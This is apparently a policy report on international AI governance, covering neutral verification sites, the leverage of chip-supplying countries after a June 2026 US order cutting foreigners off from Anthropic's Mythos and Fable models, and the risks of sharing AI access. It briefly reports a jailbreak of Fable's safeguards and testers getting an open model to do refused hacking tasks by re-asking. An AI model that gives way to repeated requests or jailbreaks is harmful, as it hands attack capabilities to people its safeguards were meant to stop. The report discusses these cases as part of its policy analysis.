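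Mikhail Gorbachev welcomed the offer on condition that the United States accepted it too. The Reagan administration refused because it wanted to keep testing weapons. The Soviet Union started testing again in February 1987. By then a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had installed seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1988 the two governments measured each other's nuclear explosions themselves. The six had offered to solve the problem of trust, but the United States objected to the moratorium itself. An offer to verify limits on AI would fail for the same reason if a government wanted to keep training larger models.

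The third project resembles a neutral data centre more closely. In 2007 Britain and Norway began studying how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country was dismantling a warhead. The inspectors had to do this without learning how the weapon worked, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries to spread that knowledge. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear state, using a mock weapon containing a harmless substitute for plutonium, and British experts played the inspectors. A second exercise followed in Britain in 2010.

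The two countries also designed a device together that would measure the radiation from a closed container and show only whether the contents met an agreed description of weapons-grade plutonium. They built it jointly so that the host could trust that it revealed nothing else and the inspectors could trust that the host hadn't rigged it. A neutral data centre would have to meet the same two requirements with far more complicated equipment.

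The exercises showed that technicians from a non-nuclear state could do useful work on a very secret subject. The United States and Sweden later joined Britain and Norway for a larger exercise at a British air base in 2017. But no treaty has used the device, and the participants were allies or close partners pretending to distrust each other, while the distrust between Chinese and American officials is real.

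### Who would count as neutral?

China and the United States have disagreed before about who is neutral. The Korean armistice of 1953, signed by Chinese and American generals, created a commission to check that neither side brought in new weapons. The American-led command chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the other side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The four had equal votes, so they often deadlocked. The Americans accused the two communist members of obstructing inspections in the North and expelled the inspection teams from the South in 1956. An AI inspectorate might fail in the same way if each leading AI state chose friendly countries as members.

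Switzerland is probably the strongest candidate to host a neutral data centre. It belongs to no military alliance, it hosted the first US–China talks on AI, and it has experience running a large public supercomputer. It is already competing to host "digital embassies", data centres in which a foreign state keeps legal control of its data. According to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*, a Swiss state secretary compared the rules digital embassies need to the Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies. A neutral data centre would need similar protection against action by Swiss courts and police.

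Basing verification in a neutral country doesn't guarantee that the equipment can be trusted, however. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred countries. They weakened many of the machines so they could read the messages. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about this since 1993. Chinese negotiators would remember the case, and would be right to insist on opening the hardware themselves.

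Singapore has better relations with both American and Chinese technology companies. Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, asks whether the country could become Asia's neutral AI hub. Singapore has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, but it gives American warships and aircraft access to its bases. It also signed Pax Silica, and was then the only Southeast Asian country to have done so (Fortune, 2025). Its largest data centres are American-run, and Washington could delay a neutral one by withholding the export licence its chips would now need.

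Norway has more experience of verification than the other three, but it is a founding member of NATO and shares intelligence with the United States about Russia's northern fleet. China also froze political contacts with Norway for six years after a Norwegian committee gave the Nobel Peace Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2010. Norway might do better to develop methods and train inspectors than to host the site. Soviet scientists worked with members from NATO countries, including Norway, in the Group of Scientific Experts because they could check the data for themselves.

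The United Arab Emirates has money, energy and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. But it hosts American forces and is building a very large AI campus for American companies. Its leading AI company, G42, removed Chinese equipment under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. Beijing could reasonably expect the Emirates to give in to such pressure again. Washington might worry about the remaining Chinese links, so both governments could distrust the Emirates as a verifier.

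Harack and colleagues suggest that a neutral state might be one of the best places for the verification site, but they don't treat neutrality as enough. The host could still seize the building, so each government might want to be able to wipe the computers there immediately. They also propose building several sites in different countries, so that governments could repeat a disputed check and no host could threaten to close the only facility. Switzerland and Singapore would make a sensible pair, since neither would have to be perfectly neutral if both had to produce the same result.

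Neutral chips might be harder to find than a neutral host country. The simplest version of the scheme relies on confidential computing, which keeps data secret even from whoever runs the machine. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that this depends on secret numbers inside each chip and on certificates from its manufacturer. If the secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, the protection fails. The leading manufacturers are American, so a data centre in Geneva could still depend on companies that the US government can pressure. According to MIRI, current chips aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the keys.

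Engineers might get around this by sealing the building and using gateways to monitor everything that enters or leaves, so that even a rigged chip couldn't send secrets out. But Harack and colleagues say a neutral data centre still faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution. They think governments could start building such a centre anyway. A third country could begin with a small site, holding data that neither the American nor the Chinese government would mind losing, and invite engineers from both countries to try to break into it.

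## Do third countries have enough leverage?

A country that wants a promise of supply, a treaty clause or a role for its inspectors has to consider what it could withhold if the United States or China refused. In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from the best American models for 18 days. The episode shows how third countries responded to losing access and which options they didn't try.

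### The June 2026 cut-off

In early June Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, to organisations in more than 15 countries. Power, water and healthcare providers were among them and used it to scan their own systems, according to Rose, Rinke and Payne in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards for public use. Three days later the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

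The order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces it to a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and to a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for an order against nearly every foreigner in the world. It is also unclear whether anything was exported, because users receive answers from the model but never its parameters. One American company sued over this on 23 June. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that the order had gone through no interagency review and hadn't needed one, S&P Global (2026) reports. These doubts did little to help foreign users, who lost access to the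 models within hours.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained in his letter, which Reuters saw, that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic believed the immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon had found it (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

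European officials objected to being treated like adversaries. The European Commission said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Several governments raised the matter with Lutnick on the first evening of the G7 summit, held in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. The leaders later discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to the most advanced models. President Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down (Newsday,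 2026).

No government is publicly known to have threatened to withhold chips, machines or investment. Macron even moved the date of the G7 summit in Evian to avoid clashing with Trump's birthday celebrations, according to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026).

### What ended it

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June for a list of approved organisations and withdrew it on 30 June. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks in the models and fix them, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. It had also added a safeguard against the jailbreak. Lutnick kept the right to impose the controls again.

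Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the new safeguard blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one, and that Commerce Department researchers tested both and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguard was that strong, it is hard to see why a worldwide cut-off was justified.

There was plenty of pressure at home. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, shows that Lutnick was also getting questions from Congress.

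Foreign governments asked for access, but there is no documented evidence that their requests changed the decision. The published reasons for the reversal concern Anthropic's safeguards and commitments. The sequence suggests that allies weren't the priority. The first easing, nine days after the summit, went to selected US organisations. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, Mythos was still open only to selected American organisations, and Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners with the US government. A foreign water company that had been using Mythos in early June was therefore worse off after the reversal than before the order. Private pressure may have sped up the reversal, since Lutnick was at Evian and heard the complaints.

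Anthropic shut out its American customers as well as foreigners, so the cut-off was expensive at home and had powerful domestic opponents. This accidentally gave foreigners some protection, which they may not have next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals and prepare to block them. Once companies can do this, the US government could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing Americans.

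A legal victory might not help much either. On the day of the first easing, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners because the US government had asked it to, without issuing an export order.

### What third countries could withhold

China showed in 2025 that withholding exports can work against the United States. In April it began requiring licences to export several rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and weapons. The resulting shortage closed a Ford plant in Chicago for a week in May. After China announced wider controls in October, the US government agreed to suspend for a year a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. It helped China that the shortage appeared within weeks, that new refineries take years to build, and that China doesn't depend on the United States for its defence.

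The table applies the same tests to third countries. The times are rough estimates because nobody has tried most of these measures against the United States.

| Source of leverage | Main holder | When withholding would hurt | Time to replace | What retaliation would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Months if servicing stops, a year or more if only sales stop | About a decade | American parts for the machines; tariffs |
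| Advanced chip-making | Taiwan | Weeks to months | Several years | Protection against China |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Weeks to months | 2–4 years | Protection against North Korea; licences for plants in China |
| Chip materials and equipment | Japan | Months | 2–5 years | Protection against China; car exports |
| Energy and capital | Gulf states | A year or more | 1–3 years | AI chips and arms |
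| Market access | EU | Up to a year to impose, then quickly | No full substitute | AI and cloud services; military support |
| Data and talent | Many countries | Years | Varies | Lost jobs and research ties |

The four chip suppliers have by far the most leverage. If the American stock of compute would otherwise grow 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, a one-year halt in new chips would leave American companies with about 30% of the compute they had expected. But they could keep running the chips they already owned, and even a complete embargo would not take away their existing models. The US government, by contrast, cut off foreign users' access to Mythos in an evening.

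The Dutch company ASML sold about 50 of its most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, in 2025. Most of the EUV machines that print American AI chips are in Taiwan and South Korea. To reduce Nvidia's supply, the Dutch government would therefore have to stop ASML from selling machines to factories in other third countries or servicing the ones they have. Those factories would lose income long before Nvidia's customers noticed a shortage.

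Taiwan could act faster than anyone else, but TSMC depended on North American customers for about three-quarters of its 2025 revenue. Taiwan's leverage is also shrinking. In a January 2026 trade deal, it promised that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and TSMC expects to have about 30% of its most advanced capacity in Arizona once its planned factories are finished.

South Korean companies had roughly four-fifths of the market for high-bandwidth memory in late 2025. Micron, an American company that is expanding, had the rest. Japan's materials might be harder to replace at short notice than one would expect from their price. Japanese firms make about nine-tenths of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits. Photoresist keeps for only months, so chipmakers can't stockpile much of it.

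Gulf states have the most leverage before they spend their money. In 2025 the Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and that November Washington approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Gulf states can still delay investments they haven't made. But they can't withdraw a data centre they have already built in Texas, and they need American permission to buy more chips for one in Abu Dhabi.

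The EU's market gives it more influence over American companies than over their government. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models was outside the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public by the time of the cut-off, so they had good reason to worry that unreliable access would scare off foreign customers.

The EU has an anti-coercion law, in force since December 2023, which lets it restrict foreign services if another government tries to coerce a member state. Using it can take up to a year and requires the votes of at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65% of the population. In January 2026 some leaders wanted to use it after President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland. He dropped the threat before the EU had decided whether to do so. Share prices had also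 fallen, so it isn't clear how much the European response mattered.

Talent is hard to use as leverage, because a democracy can't order its emigrants to come home. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's own models, which hindered them more than any foreign government could have. Third countries could use such moments to recruit, but this would take years to weaken a leader in AI. Data also gives them limited leverage, because developers already have most public data. Governments could put conditions on new material such as health records, but this would help mainly in bargaining over medical AI.

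### How the Netherlands used its chokepoint

The Netherlands has been restricting exports of chip-making machines since 2019, always against China and mostly at American request.

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. American officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but US export rules covered a foreign product only if it was at least 25% American by value, and the machine fell below that threshold. They had to persuade the Dutch government, which at this stage had a real choice. It let the licence lapse in 2019 and has never allowed an EUV sale to China.

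In October 2022 the United States imposed its own export controls on equipment for making advanced chips and wanted other suppliers to match them. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to do so in January 2023, and from that September ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, which are a generation older than its EUV machines. Days after the Dutch published the rule, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

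The United States then widened its reach in October 2023 by removing the 25% threshold for US content in some older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories. A single American part could now bring such a machine under US rules, unless the exporting country had an equivalent control. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licensing for these machines. This let the government decide on ASML's exports of them again, but only because it had adopted much the same restriction.

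American rules therefore weaken a Dutch threat to sell to China more than a Dutch threat to refuse sales to American companies. The US government can use the rules to stop ASML from selling to China, which makes it hard for the Netherlands to switch sides in the way Forethought describes. It can't use them to force the Netherlands to sell a machine to an American company. But ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could respond to a refusal by withholding this essential part, which would leave both countries without the machines.

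ASML's interests also differed from its government's. It opposed several of the controls because China was a large customer, which still accounted for 33% of its machine sales in 2025. When ASML considered expanding abroad in 2024, the Dutch government set aside €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training to keep it near Eindhoven. A government that has to spend money to keep a company will hesitate to order it to give up its best customers.

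Countries that rely on American defence have a similar reason to hesitate. The Netherlands depends on NATO and flies American F-35s. South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops, and Japan roughly twice as many. None of these governments would lightly risk its security over the price of an AI model. Washington can also impose smaller penalties. In 2025 it revoked the open-ended waivers for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants, then granted approval for 2026 only, so both companies now need its approval every year.

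The Dutch have also learned how quickly retaliation can work. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because it feared the company would move its technology to China. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories in early October. The chips cost very little, but carmakers ran short of them within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its takeover order on 19 November.

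The Netherlands has used its chokepoint effectively, since China still can't buy an EUV machine. In return, the US government consulted it and exempted it from a December 2024 rule on foreign-made equipment. But despite seven years of cooperation, the Dutch got no exception on 12 June 2026, when they lost access to Mythos and Fable along with everyone else. We don't know whether the Netherlands ever asked for guaranteed access to AI. Its best chance would have been in late 2022, when Washington needed a Dutch signature and Dutch controls were not yet in place.

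### Why coalitions come apart

A single supplier country could stop production of advanced AI chips, because every step in making them is necessary. Allies would protect it from US retaliation, though they would add little to its power to stop production. The US government could easily punish one country, but punishing four of its main suppliers would badly hurt the US itself. The country would lose this protection if the others made separate deals.

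In the tariff disputes of 2025, US trading partners settled with Washington one by one. Japan reached a deal on 22 July, promising $550 billion of investment in exchange for a 15% tariff. The EU settled five days later and South Korea three days after that. Each government was afraid of being left with a higher tariff than its competitors, so waiting became worse as more of them signed.

An example with invented numbers shows how a joint demand can fail even among countries that mean to cooperate. Suppose four suppliers demand guaranteed access to frontier models. Success is worth 4 to each, but each loses 1 by holding out. The US government offers each supplier a private deal worth 2. If one accepts, the rest give in under the pressure and the demand fails. Suppose each supplier thinks each of the others is 90% likely to hold out. The chance that all three do is about 73%, so holding out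 is worth 4 × 0.73 − 1, or about 1.9. The private deal is worth slightly more, so all four have a reason to take it.

There are several ways to change the sum:

1. **Spare members.** If a fifth supplier joins and any four can withstand the pressure, a member that stays needs only three of the other four to do the same. The chance of that is 95%, and holding out is worth about 2.8. Washington would have to buy off two countries, not one.
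2. **Side payments.** In the four-country version, a payment of 0.2 to each member that holds out would be enough to beat the private deal.
3. **Equal terms.** Members could agree to accept nothing from a leader that it doesn't offer to all of them. A private deal worth 2 would then cost Washington 8.

Compensation has worked on a small scale. China blocked Lithuanian goods in late 2021 after Taiwan opened an office in Vilnius under its own name. Taiwan responded with a $200 million investment fund and offered $1 billion in credit, while the European Commission allowed Lithuania to spend €130 million on the affected companies. The office stayed open. But TSMC's North American sales were worth about $90 billion in 2025, and no coalition will replace that. Side payments could cover a short delay in deliveries or support a member that has lost a smaller market.

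A coalition of suppliers could also wait to act until enough countries had joined, but the threshold should be based on their shares of particular chokepoints. The GDP and population thresholds in the ControlAI and Conjecture plan would let a large coalition start without any of the countries that make advanced chips. A threshold also gives the last country needed a lot of bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had to be ratified by countries responsible for 55% of rich countries' 1990 emissions. After the United States pulled out, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia, which ratified it in 2004 after the EU agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization. Counting several alternative suppliers towards the threshold would reduce this problem, but there is no alternative to ASML.

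Members also need a commitment they would keep. Others might believe a rule that delays licences for new chip-making equipment by one day for every day that any member is cut off. After the June order, that would have meant a delay of 18 days. Chipmakers could tolerate this, Washington would have a reason to shorten the cut-off, and the penalty would end by itself. Nobody would believe that Japan and the Netherlands would shut down the chip industry because one member had lost access to a chatbot. The members would have to write the day-for-day rule into law beforehand, because American diplomats would probably press any minister who could waive it.

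It is easier to organise a coalition around access to AI than around restraint, because members can keep the benefits of access to themselves. A leader can promise models to members and withhold them from countries that desert, whereas a coalition against superintelligence would protect deserters too.

### Enough leverage for what?

Third countries can probably keep ordinary commercial access to American models most of the time. Fable was back within three weeks, and companies about to sell shares want foreign customers. Their access depends more on the sellers' interests than on any threat third countries could make. The evidence is much weaker for models with serious military or cyber uses, such as Mythos, which returned more slowly.

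According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe should secure access with contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. This looks feasible for the chip suppliers if they bargain early. Countries with only a market to offer would have to rely on the EU or a coalition, and poorer importers have almost nothing to threaten with.

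The chip suppliers have also gained a place in negotiations before. In 2022–23, the US government brought the Netherlands and Japan into talks on restricting China because its own rules weren't enough. But no third country has had a comparable say over what American companies build. The suppliers would have more leverage if the United States and China wanted a verified agreement, because inspectors would need access to chip factories. Until then, the suppliers can't use that access to bargain.

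Stopping a leader is much harder. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, with American support throughout, yet Chinese companies still train models close to the frontier. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which is expected to produce working chips between 2028 and 2030. The export controls have probably delayed Chinese chip-making by years, but they haven't stopped China from competing in AI.

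Third countries have never tried anything similar against the United States, and they would have to do it without American support and in the face of American retaliation. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all took part, they could slow American companies severely within a year. But Taiwan would risk losing the American protection it relies on against invasion, and American companies would still have the world's largest stock of AI chips to train on in the meantime.

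## Can access be widened without spreading danger?

Even if third countries could demand a share of frontier AI, governments would have to decide what was safe to share. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues for sharing on moral grounds by comparing two inventions. The Chamberlens, a London family of barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Other doctors might have used them to save mothers and babies who died in that time. Volvo let other carmakers use its 1959 three-point seat belt design without paying royalties, and the belt spread quickly around the world. The paper concludes that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it.

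Wider access to AI can spread danger because the same capabilities can be used to help or harm. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement to a UN meeting in Geneva, the European Union noted that AI can help run a power grid and can also probe it for weaknesses. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. This could help a hospital laboratory in Nairobi, and it might also help someone trying to grow a pathogen, though that person would still need materials and practical skill.

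Sharing also affects whether governments will agree to restrain AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to offer AI resources to countries that sign an agreement, and reports that sharing may also appeal to leading states that want more of the world market. But a leader that shares too much has less reason to sign, because sharing shrinks its lead. If a competitor is four months behind and keeps working while the leader pauses, it catches up in about four months. And if everyone can download a nearly equal model, a promise of access gives other countries little reason to sign.

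### What there is to share

Harack and colleagues, who study the verification of both transfers and limits, expect the risk of later misuse to remain the main obstacle to sharing even after years of better verification. That risk depends on what the supplier hands over.

| What is shared | What the recipient gains | What the supplier can still withdraw | Misuse it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished benefits, such as medicines or revenue | Health or income, but no control over AI | Future deliveries and payments | Almost none through AI |
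| Use of a hosted model | The best capabilities while the service lasts | Everything, within hours | Whatever gets past the supplier's monitoring |
| Guaranteed compute | The means to run or train models of its choice | Cloud access at once; for chips, only new sales and servicing | Banned training, resale |
| Open weights | A permanent copy it can adapt and run privately | Only later versions | Any use by anyone with enough compute |
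| Know-how | The ability to build and improve models | Nothing already taught | Secret development, onward spread |

Finished benefits are the safest to share, because a company can give away a drug without giving away the model that designed it. Cash is even simpler. Harack and colleagues note that a recipient of cash may not have to prove anything to the supplier, though the recipient might want to check the supplier's accounts if payments depend on revenue. The sums might be small at first. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. One percent of that, divided among the tenth of humanity living on less than about $3 a day, would be roughly 80 cents each per year. Much of the value of AI will probably come from what other companies make with it, so a supplier could do more good by sharing vaccines or crop varieties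 than by sharing cash.

One moral argument for sharing AI also supports sharing its finished benefits, such as new drugs, more strongly than sharing the models themselves. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people have a human right to essential goods, and that technology is often the best way to provide them. But they accept that this argument weakens once basic needs are met. It would justify giving a clinic an AI-designed malaria drug, but not giving a rich country's defence ministry the latest model. They also argue for wider sharing on the basis of luck, fairness and the many people whose knowledge contributed to each invention.

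Access to a hosted model gives the recipient more than finished benefits, and the supplier can still watch for misuse and ban users. The recipient has to make sure nobody resells the access, and the supplier may have to prove that it is running the promised model and not copying the recipient's data. Harack and colleagues think technical checks could help with all of this, but not with the danger of being cut off. Protection against that depends on political commitments like those in an access guarantee.

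Guaranteed compute gives a country more choice. Harack and colleagues expect that most states won't be able to build specialised AI data centres for several years, so access to foreign ones may be the only realistic option. The supplier would keep the hardware on its own soil and could check for banned training there. If it shipped the chips instead, the recipient would have to show that it wasn't reselling them. Money is another obstacle. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes special AI funds at the World Bank and regional development banks, with debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets for building technical capacity. This would help countries that have neither chips nor anything to trade for them.

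Open weights offer the most independence for the least money. CFG, a European think tank, reports that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa. A Ukrainian contributor to a Tony Blair Institute report says Ukraine based its national language model on Google's open-weight Gemma because it wanted to own the part that adapts the model to its needs.

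Nobody can recall a dangerous open model, because users keep the copies they download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can also remove the model's safeguards and run it on private systems that nobody monitors. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times. Running the largest models still takes a lot of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which covers a report by the non-profit Mozilla, says that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's set-up for running it uses at least 64 AI chips. Few schools or lone criminals own that much hardware, but they could rent it.

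Know-how is the hardest to control because a country can't take it back once foreign engineers have learned it. This matters less for knowledge about safety, because sharing it may also benefit the supplier. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union that helped prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But when it considered sharing similar technology with Pakistan, Pakistani officials worried that the Americans could use it to disable Pakistan's weapons. Harack and colleagues say no method available at the time could settle whether this was possible. A country offered a foreign tool for securing its AI models might have the same worry.

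### What a delay costs

One compromise is to share capabilities after a delay. A country would get a model, or permission to publish one, some months after the leader first had it. If some measure of capability doubles every *D* months, the leader's score is 2<sup>L/D</sup> times that of a country *L* months behind.

| Lag | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
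| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |

A fixed delay sets a country back further when progress speeds up. A year's wait might be tolerable if the doubling time is seven months, but if it is four months, the country would fall behind by a factor of eight.

On its index of overall capability, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of IKEA furniture. On hacking tasks, AISI found a lag of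 four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Mozilla applied the same idea to data from the research group METR, which measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take people. Mozilla found that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed models, whose task length doubled every 5.5 months. By the formula above, closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Mozilla also found that open models' task length doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but the trends cover a short period and Mozilla campaigns for open models.

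Leicht expects something closer to the opposite. He suggested in his 80,000 Hours interview that the American lead might realistically be 12 months, partly because followers have been learning from frontier models that may not stay visible. If he is right, the bottom row of the table is a better guide than the top row.

None of these ratios measures power. A model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't worth twice as much to an army or an economy. If a drug trial takes six years, designing the drug four months earlier makes little difference. But an attacker who has a new hacking tool four months before the defenders might get into every hospital in a country.

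Averages also hide sudden jumps in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will match those gains. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers later found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, even though it set a new record for open models. A country relying on open models could be close to the frontier in writing software but far behind in defending its networks.

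The ratios also leave out how many copies of a model a country can run. Suppose a country has 1% of the world's compute and a model four months behind the best. If scores double every four months, its model scores half as high as the best one, but the United States, with about 72% of the compute, can run 72 times as many copies of a similar-sized model. For most third countries, the shortage of chips is probably a bigger disadvantage than the delay. Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, so a lag measured from release dates understates the developers' lead.

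### The fast-follower objection

Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, suggested that middle powers could build an open-weight model that trails the frontier by a few months. They could tell the US government that the best open model would then no longer be Chinese. Leicht thinks American officials would object for two reasons. If the model trailed by four months, officials would have only that long to prepare defences against any dangerous capability before terrorists and hostile states had it too. American companies would also have only four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it.

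However, Chinese releases already set a deadline for building defences. CFG reports that nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, so a European or Canadian open model with the same lag wouldn't shorten that deadline. Such a model would matter more if Chinese companies fell behind or stopped publishing, because the middle powers would then be creating the danger. A project that governments intend as insurance against the end of Chinese releases would therefore do the most harm if those releases ended.

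The deadline also affects some countries more than others. AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but only defenders who can use the closed models get that time. A foreign water company that lost access to Mythos in June 2026 got no benefit from the American lead. Giving such companies early access would help them more than discouraging the release of one more open model. The supplier would also give up little, since it could still monitor them.

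Attackers already benefit from low prices. One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt cost around $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results overstate how well the models would do against a well-protected company.

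Leicht's point about revenue has become stronger. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, and one investor expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. Cloutier and colleagues think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, and that cheap, capable open models would be disastrous for the leading labs' margins. But Tom's Hardware cites data showing that closed providers earned 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, from May to September 2025, though this was before the strongest open models appeared.

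Lower margins for American labs may not be bad for third countries. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends that middle powers pool their money for an open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the race competitive. No lab could then charge whatever it liked, so customers would pay less. American businesses are also divided over open models. In an open letter in August, Microsoft (2026) argues that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem, not on a single frontier model. Leicht is probably right that OpenAI and Anthropic would lobby against a publicly funded competitor, but other American companies would like cheap models to build on.

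The danger to defenders is the more serious objection. A follower could reduce it by publishing each model a year after the frontier reached the same level, which would give defenders three times as long as a four-month delay. This would matter little for routine work, but anyone defending a bank would need a better model from elsewhere. The follower could also try to remove dangerous skills before publishing, but Harack and colleagues say it is unclear whether even a capable team could make current types of model reliably safe this way. Hacking skills are particularly hard to remove without losing useful ones, because finding a flaw in software is also the first step in fixing it.

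### The nuclear bargain

Governments have tried before to spread the benefits of a dangerous technology. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was a bargain between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. Article III requires countries without weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, which means inspectors check their records and visit their plants. Members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to these countries only under safeguards. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI, which third countries had pressed for, obliges all parties to pursue disarmament talks.

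Under the bargain with countries that lack nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency both promotes nuclear technology and checks that they don't use it for weapons. These tasks can conflict, because an agency that promotes nuclear power has some reason to avoid accusing the countries that use it. But combining them also gives poorer countries a reason to support inspections that mainly benefit others. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recommends considering similar incentives for AI.

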